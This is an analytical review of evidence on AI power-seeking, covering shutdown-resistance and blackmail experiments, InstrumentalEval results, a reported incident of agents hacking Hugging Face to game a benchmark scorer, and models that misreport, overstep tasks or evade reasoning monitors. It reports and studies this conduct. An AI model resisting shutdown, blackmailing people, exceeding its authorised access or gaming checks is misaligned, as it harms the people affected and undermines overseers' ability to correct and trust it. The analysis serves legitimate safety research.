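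*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) adds that a catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the final goals an agent might have. So an agent that avoids shutdown to carry out a harmless task might still accept shutdown if continuing would lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith agrees that capable systems will probably understand what people want, since they need that understanding to be useful. He is more concerned about whether they will pursue what people want for its own sake. Understanding doesn't guarantee this, just as embezzlers usually understand their employer's rules but break them anyway.

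### One question, one year and one cure

How useful the convergent subgoals are, and how clearly a request limits them, varies a lot between tasks. A user might ask a single factual question that the agent has a 95% chance of answering correctly. Taking over a second computer to check its work would raise this to 96%, but if that carried even a 2% risk that the user would notice and cancel the request, the agent would do better to leave the other computer alone. Staying on helps only until the agent has given its answer, after which the operators can switch it off without affecting the task. The request also implicitly rules out taking over computers, since nobody who asks a simple question expects that. A harder question, such as whether a famous mathematical conjecture is true, could take any amount of computing power to answer.

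An agent running a business for a year has many more uses for resources. At a return of 3% a month, each dollar it invests at the start becomes about $1.43 by the end. Account access and customer information also help. If there is a 2% chance each month that the owner will switch the agent off, it has about a 78% chance of running the business for the whole year, and preventing shutdown would raise that to 100%.

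But the agent is running the business for the owner, who sets the budget and is entitled to stop the agent. The law rules out fraud, and disempowering humanity would be bad for a business that needs customers. Within these limits, the owner is asking the agent to acquire resources, since that is how a business makes a profit. Some of the limits are vague. The owner may never have said whether the agent can take out a loan or sign a contract that lasts beyond the end of the year.

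A request to cure a disease as fast as possible has no budget or end date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Thorstad quotes, imagined asking a superintelligent system for the fastest possible cure for cancer, which kills someone every 3.5 seconds. In his example, the system gives everyone alive several tumours within weeks so that it can test possible cures.

At that death rate, finding the cure a day earlier would save about 25,000 lives. Suppose finding it would take ten years, five of laboratory work, which speeds up in proportion to resources, and five of following patients, which doesn't speed up. Doubling the agent's resources would then save two and a half years, or about 22 million lives. Multiplying its resources by a hundred would save just under five years, so most of the additional resources would make little difference. Avoiding shutdown might not help much either.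 If the operators replaced the agent the next day with an equally good one that could continue from the same point, the shutdown would delay the work by about a day.

People want to cure cancer to prevent suffering and death, so the purpose of the request rules out Russell's scenario. Thorstad got the same answer from GPT-4o. It is less clear whether the request rules out pressing hospitals for patient records or taking computing time from less urgent research, and a person with the same assignment might be tempted to do both.

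### InstrumentalEval and the effect of training

Yufei He and colleagues tried to measure how often language models favour convergent subgoals when given a task. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned and deceiving people. The model under test describes what it would do in each scenario but doesn't carry it out, and a second model judges whether the response shows the behaviour in question.

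Some of the scenarios encourage the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and it is asked for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, it has to report a delay to a boss who cares only about results and may replace the model.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes this behaviour more common. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, at 16 points in its training. Its training used example responses first, then comparisons between better and worse responses, and finally reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding. The judge, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses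 that scored at least 0.5 as instrumental.

| Point in training | Share of responses counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After example responses | 25.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Reinforcement learning therefore raised the rate at first but later reduced it to less than half its level after the example responses. Between that point and the final model, 13 scenarios stopped producing instrumental responses and three started. The *p*-values in the paper's abstract differ from those in its main text, but all are 0.03 or lower, so the overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger model from the same family showed a similar decline, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

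The peak at step 200 is less certain, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on only about 55% of the responses at that point, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text). If later versions of the model reasoned for longer, some responses might have been cut off before describing a plan.

The decline may have occurred because the training problems gave the model no use for convergent subgoals. Avoiding shutdown or acquiring money doesn't help with a maths problem that takes a few minutes. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, but caution that a model may stop expressing such plans without losing whatever produced them. Training a model to run a business for a year could have a different effect.

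To compare types of scenario, the researchers also labelled 41 as harmful in tone, 37 as serving a social good and 44 as presenting people as obstacles, with some scenarios getting more than one label. On average, these labels explained only about 15% of the variation in scores at a given point in training. This doesn't establish that the behaviour is equally common for all kinds of goals, because the labels describe how the prompts present the tasks as well as what the tasks are for.

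The wording of a prompt can make a much larger difference than that. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, used InstrumentalEval to test six versions of the language model Qwen3. Each scenario ended with a short instruction either to prioritise completing the objective without interruption or to be transparent and accept human overrides. The largest instruction-trained version gave instrumental responses 81.7% of the time with the first instruction and 2.8% with the second. The tasks were the same both times, so neither figure measures the share of tasks that lead this model to favour convergent subgoals.

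### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, tested whether models would let a shutdown interrupt their work. By Thorstad's account, they gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

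Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over every other instruction. Thorstad doesn't find the original rates surprising, since the researchers had told the models to complete a task and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that the researchers studied only one task, which involved no significant harm, and that a single model accounted for most of the remaining problem.

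In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated the behaviour with Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In their version, the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so shutting down early meant failing the task. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of four sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Complete the maths task | 7% |
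| The same, but allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the maths task | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one after shutdown | 100% |

Anything except immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure to comply, including attempts to submit answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

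The researchers also tried asking for shutdown only after Gemini had submitted its answers, and it complied every time, even with the original instructions. This fits the single-question example, where staying on is no longer useful once the agent has answered. The researchers conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, although they don't rule out a mild preference for survival. Gemini often seemed to think that getting around the shutdown might be the real puzzle.

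The post led to a debate about whether this counts as instrumental convergence. One of the investigators distinguished a "narrow" kind, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a tendency to preserve itself in every situation. Another commenter replied that the narrow kind is enough for the thesis, because even if an agent got a new goal in every conversation, nearly every goal would give it a new reason to avoid shutdown.

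The investigator thought the distinction still mattered, because users who can set a model's goal in words can probably set limits on it in words too. The commenter doubted that anyone could list every harmful subgoal in advance. The commenter seems right that no lasting survival drive is necessary for counting tasks. But the subgoal was not very strong in these tests, since a clear instruction was enough to override it.

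### Blackmail with and without an assigned goal

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in situations where they could do serious harm to avoid replacement. Each model acted as an email agent at a fictional company and learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the model's instructions were to serve American interests, while the fictional company was moving towards a more global approach.

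In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80%, GPT-4o 15% and Qwen3-235B 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, but a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%.

The researchers also tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. When they gave the models no specific goal and the emails described a replacement with the same priorities but better performance, most models still resorted to blackmail in some runs. Some reasoned that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down would harm it. Others didn't trust the description of the new model, and some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of this came from a desire to survive and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up. A conflict over goals could also lead to harmful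 behaviour without a threat of replacement. With neither a threat nor a conflict, the models did nothing harmful.

Blackmail therefore did not require an assigned goal. However, models without one still had a job at the company, and some seem to have treated staying on as part of doing it well. The results are also a problem for the argument that competent systems will understand the limits that come with a task. Anthropic reports that models recognised the ethical constraints and went ahead anyway, often after direct instructions not to.

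The researchers designed the scenario to leave no good alternative. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive or the board in time, and that anyone who replaced the executive would share his views. Anthropic says the models preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when they had them. The wording may have mattered here too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a comment about a test in which the self-preservation seemed to depend on one line of the models' instructions.

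### From test scenarios to ordinary use

A test's authors choose its scenarios, so the result is a rate within those scenarios and not across everything people ask AI systems to do. To get the overall rate, we would also need to know how often each kind of situation occurs:

$$\Pr(\text{behaviour})=\sum_s \Pr(s)\,\Pr(\text{behaviour}\mid s).$$

Suppose a model resorts to blackmail in 96% of situations like the one Anthropic tested, that one in 100,000 uses leads to such a situation, and that the model never blackmails anyone otherwise. The overall rate would be slightly below one in 100,000, but a billion uses would still include about 9,600 cases. Nobody has good estimates of how often these situations occur, and developers may change or withdraw models that behave badly in tests.

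Tests are more useful for finding out what models can do and which changes to a scenario affect their behaviour. Even then, a model may act differently in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic asked Claude to judge, before acting, whether its situation was real, and Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real.

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from outside such scenarios. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark left their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A researcher from Redwood Research and two members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR inferred that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, says in a post with the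 same title that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

In this case, a task with a definite score was enough to make access to someone else's computers useful, and the agents ignored limits that the people running the benchmark surely expected them to follow. We can't tell from this incident how common such behavior is. The benchmark was about hacking, so it may have made hacking a more obvious option than most paid tasks would.

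The mix of tasks is changing as well. METR has found that models can complete increasingly long tasks, measured by the time they take skilled people, but it warns that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, which is far less than a year of running a business. If people give AI systems longer projects as their abilities improve, staying on and acquiring resources will probably be helpful in a larger share of uses, even if the models become no more inclined to break the rules.

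## Selection of which agents gain influence

Power-seeking could be rare across all uses of AI but common among the few systems that control a lot. Arguments about catastrophe mostly concern those few systems. An agent's goals can affect whether it becomes one of them.

Suppose a share *q* of agents seek power, and each of them is *r* times as likely as any other agent to become influential. Their share among influential agents is then

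$$\frac{qr}{qr+1-q}.$$

If 5% of agents seek power and they are 20 times as likely as other agents to gain influence, they make up 51% of influential agents. If they are only a tenth as likely, they make up 0.5%. Even if 90% of agents seek power, they make up only 47% of influential agents when they are a tenth as likely as others to gain influence. A claim about "most goals" can therefore be false of agents in general and true of influential ones, or the reverse.

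The formula multiplies the odds by *r*. With *q* at 5%, the odds are 1 to 19, and an *r* of 20 makes them 20 to 19. If agents must pass several stages to become influential, each stage has its own multiplier, and *r* is their product. For example, training might triple the odds, a safety test before release might cut them to a tenth, and customers might double them. Then *r* is 0.6, and the share falls from 5% to 3%. For a developer that skipped the test, *r* would be 6 and the share would rise to 24%. These numbers are invented. For real systems, we can say something about whether each stage raises or lowers the odds, but very little about by how much.

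### Training that rewards results

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that training could produce patterns that try to expand their own influence, as corrupt bureaucrats and growth-obsessed companies do. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps the ones that score well. Policies that seek influence and understand the world well enough will also score well, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence later.

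By itself, this implies only that training doesn't filter out influence-seekers. A policy that straightforwardly pursues its developers' goals also scores well, and if both kinds score equally, *r* is 1. Their proportions after training then depend on how often training comes across each kind, which Christiano says he doesn't know.

Christiano is concerned because a wide variety of goals lead to influence-seeking, but this is a counting argument that leaves out inductive bias. He is reassured that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to score well by seeking influence. But if its goal is still slightly wrong by then, a little more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as a better grasp of the goal would. Christiano finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default,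 and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

Training can push *r* above 1 if developers score something that is easier to change than the result they want. Suppose they want a system to reduce crime, but score it on the number of crimes people report. A system that prevents crimes and also discourages people from reporting them will score better than one that only prevents crimes. Training would then favour systems that manipulate people, though not necessarily ones with a general desire for power.

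### Different motives behind the same behaviour

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which predicts an AI system's motivations from how training selected it. In the model, selection acts on "cognitive patterns" inside the system that influence its behaviour. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), explains that the question is which patterns do most to get themselves selected through their actions in training. The model represents the possible consequences of those actions as a causal graph. One consequence is that the pattern has influence after deployment, and patterns that are good at bringing this about are more likely to drive the deployed system's behaviour.

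The follow-up names three kinds of pattern that would do well by this standard.

| Kind of pattern | What it values for its own sake | What it might do after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Influence in deployment, or something that leads to it, such as reward | Find new ways to get reward or be selected |
| Schemer | Almost any long-term outcome | Disable oversight, influence how developers align later models, and eventually take control |
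| Kludge | A mixture of things that led to high scores in training, such as flattering the user | Probably nothing very new or ambitious |

Only schemers seek influence as an instrumental subgoal. A fitness-seeker values influence or something close to it for its own sake, and a kludge may have no plan to gain influence at all. So even if most influential systems sought influence, this wouldn't confirm that most final goals lead to seeking it.

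If a single behaviour scores best in training, all three kinds will produce it, so developers can't tell them apart by watching. Selecting for that behaviour also leaves their proportions unchanged. If training finds ten kludges for every schemer and they all score equally well, the ratio will still be ten to one afterwards.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that current systems often take unintended actions to score well, such as training on test data or playing down problems. It describes this behaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. However, a kludge would act the same way, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns against inferring a motive from such actions. A competent reward-seeker would have a reason to try manipulation or a takeover if either became a good way to get reward, while a kludge would be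 unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently.

Fitness-seekers also differ in how useful power is to them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one kind that cares only about the return on its current action, and another that wants influence in deployment even if it has to give up reward. A third post, *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, compares motives like these to hunger, an evolved motive that is now fairly cheap to satisfy. It suggests that developers should satisfy such preferences directly, so that systems don't have to evade control to satisfy them.

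The behavioural selection model leaves out what happens when a system reflects on its own motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that reflection might be the main cause of those motives. It also predicts that culture will shape AI motives, as it does human ones, once systems have better memory and communicate more effectively with one another. The motives of influential systems could then change after developers finish selecting them.

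### Customers and competing companies

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to favour agents that deceive people and gain power. In his scenario, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first is allowed to do and can also break the law, so it should do at least as well at its task if it judges the risks correctly. Other companies then copy the less responsible company or lose business. They also stop checking agents that haven't needed correcting for months, and eventually give them vague tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire people.

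The strength of this pressure probably depends on who bears the losses when an agent oversteps its limits. Customers have a good reason to avoid an agent that spends their money without permission, but less reason to avoid one that misleads their competitors. Liability laws can change this by making customers pay for harm to others. Customers also act only on what they notice, and Hendrycks points out that an agent can spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful.

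He describes how AI developers moved from programs like Deep Blue, which played chess using explicit rules that people could inspect, to deep learning systems that perform better but are harder to understand. This suggests that companies will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that they will choose systems that seek power. His web browser example arguably counts against him. Some websites required Internet Explorer, and Microsoft stopped users from removing it, but people abandoned it anyway because it was slow, unstable and insecure.

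### Agents that stay on, spread or seek influence

Some agents may last longer because they are harder to remove. Hendrycks compares an AI system that is easy to deactivate with one so closely integrated into daily operations that deactivating it would be inconvenient. The second is more likely to survive.

The shutdown example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 5% of agents always resist shutdown successfully, and each month there is a 10% chance that the operators try to shut down any given agent. After two years, only 8% of the agents that accept shutdown are still running, so the resisters make up 40% of the remaining agents, even though no agent's goal has changed.

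The result depends on what the operators do next. If they replace every agent they shut down with a new one, and 5% of new agents resist, the share of agents that resist is only about 16% after two years. If they replace each agent with an exact copy of itself, the share stays at 5%. They could also withdraw every copy of a model after a single case of resistance, which would make *r* very small.

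An agent that copied itself to other computers without permission would gain influence in a similar way, and its copies would have the same goals. Agents could also affect later models through their work. In a passage of its GPT-6.2 system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI describes how a model working on AI research might alter test results or produce unsuitable training data. If nobody noticed, this could weaken the safety measures for future models.

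For agents that deliberately seek influence, *r* depends on how often they succeed. Suppose one in 100 ordinary agents becomes influential. If a fifth of influence-seekers succeed and developers remove the rest, *r* is 20. If only one in a thousand succeeds, *r* is 0.1. More capable agents would presumably succeed more often. Weaker ones could avoid removal by waiting, and Christiano expects influence-seekers to make themselves useful and appear harmless at first. In his scenario, they stop cooperating only when people can no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once.

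Heylighen's objection that language models have no evolved drive to survive would be weaker for agents that had to keep themselves running, perhaps by earning money to pay for their computing power. Selection might then give them something like the mechanisms that steer animals away from danger, such as the sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter berries. Hendrycks's argument doesn't require a survival drive, because he counts any behaviour as selfish if it helps a system propagate, often at the expense of others.

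### Variation, inheritance and repeated rounds

Hendrycks bases his prediction on three conditions for natural selection set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will easily meet all three, and that any similarity between generations satisfies the second. But a new model can resemble its predecessor in its abilities without having the same goals.

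The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of the conditions, separates selection from inheritance:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here, *z* is 1 for an agent that seeks power and 0 for one that doesn't, and *w* is the number of successors the agent has. A bar means an average over all agents, so Δ*z̄* is the change in the share of power-seekers from one generation to the next. The covariance measures selection and is positive when power-seekers have more successors than other agents. In the last term, Δ*z* is the difference in *z* between an agent and its successors, which includes the effects of retraining.

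If *q* is 5% and *r* is 20, selection alone raises the share of power-seekers to 51%. If retraining then makes half of the power-seekers' successors compliant, the share falls to 26% in the next generation. If developers trained each new model so thoroughly that its goals didn't depend on its predecessor's, the share would return to 5% each generation.

Inheritance is especially important when selection is weak. If *r* is 1.5 and successors always inherit their predecessors' goals, power-seekers grow from 5% to a majority after eight rounds. If half of each new generation instead gets its goals from a fresh draw, with a 5% chance of seeking power, the share of power-seekers among new agents never rises above about 9%.

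Selection can favour power-seeking only if agents vary in whether they seek power. Suppose three models do nearly all the influential work, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeking power. There is then an 86% chance that none of them does, which would leave selection nothing to favour. With 100 independently trained models, each with the same 5% chance, at least one almost certainly seeks power. Hendrycks expects companies and individuals to use many specialised agents. But if most of these are copies of a few models with different instructions, their underlying goals may vary much less than their tasks.

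Hendrycks also predicts that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime once AI systems develop their own successors. Today, developers usually take months to produce a new version, which limits how far selection can build up a trait that starts out weak or rare. But the original calculation needs only one round of selection, since an *r* of 20 is enough to turn 5% into a majority of influential agents. Christiano's argument doesn't need generations of agents either, because the selection he describes can happen while developers train a single model.

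### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers also select for compliance, partly by deciding which models to release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model sometimes used external tools even when this could be unsafe.

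The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before completing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. Customers who want persistent agents may therefore encourage developers to build ones that overstep. In this case, OpenAI selected against overstepping by giving up a more persistent model because it didn't respect limits well enough. Overstepping may or may not involve a desire for power.

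Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. That training could teach later versions to respect limits in general, or only when someone seems to be checking. Christiano had warned about the second possibility, arguing that if developers give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence.

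A test can reduce overstepping while making the remaining cases harder to find. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidate models, 80 overstep openly, 20 overstep only when they expect nobody to notice, and 900 never do. If a test rejects 95% of the open oversteppers and 10% of each other group, it passes 4 open oversteppers, 18 hidden ones and 810 models that never overstep. The share that overstep falls from 10% to less than 3%, but more than four fifths of the remaining oversteppers are now hidden.

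OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving the earlier version, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says the new model performed about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the last version it had released. This suggests OpenAI fixed much of the visible problem. But the scores are less reassuring because the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test. In some tests, it was also better at evading systems that monitor a model's written reasoning.

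There is also some evidence that the tests measure more than a model's ability to look good. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test checks for. These models respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, and one would expect the opposite if they were only pretending to comply. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in ordinary use.

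Different tests can favour different models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would carry out simulated software supply-chain attacks without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have acted differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, a developer choosing between the two models on OpenAI's tests would have released GPT-6 Astra, but might have kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the institute's results.
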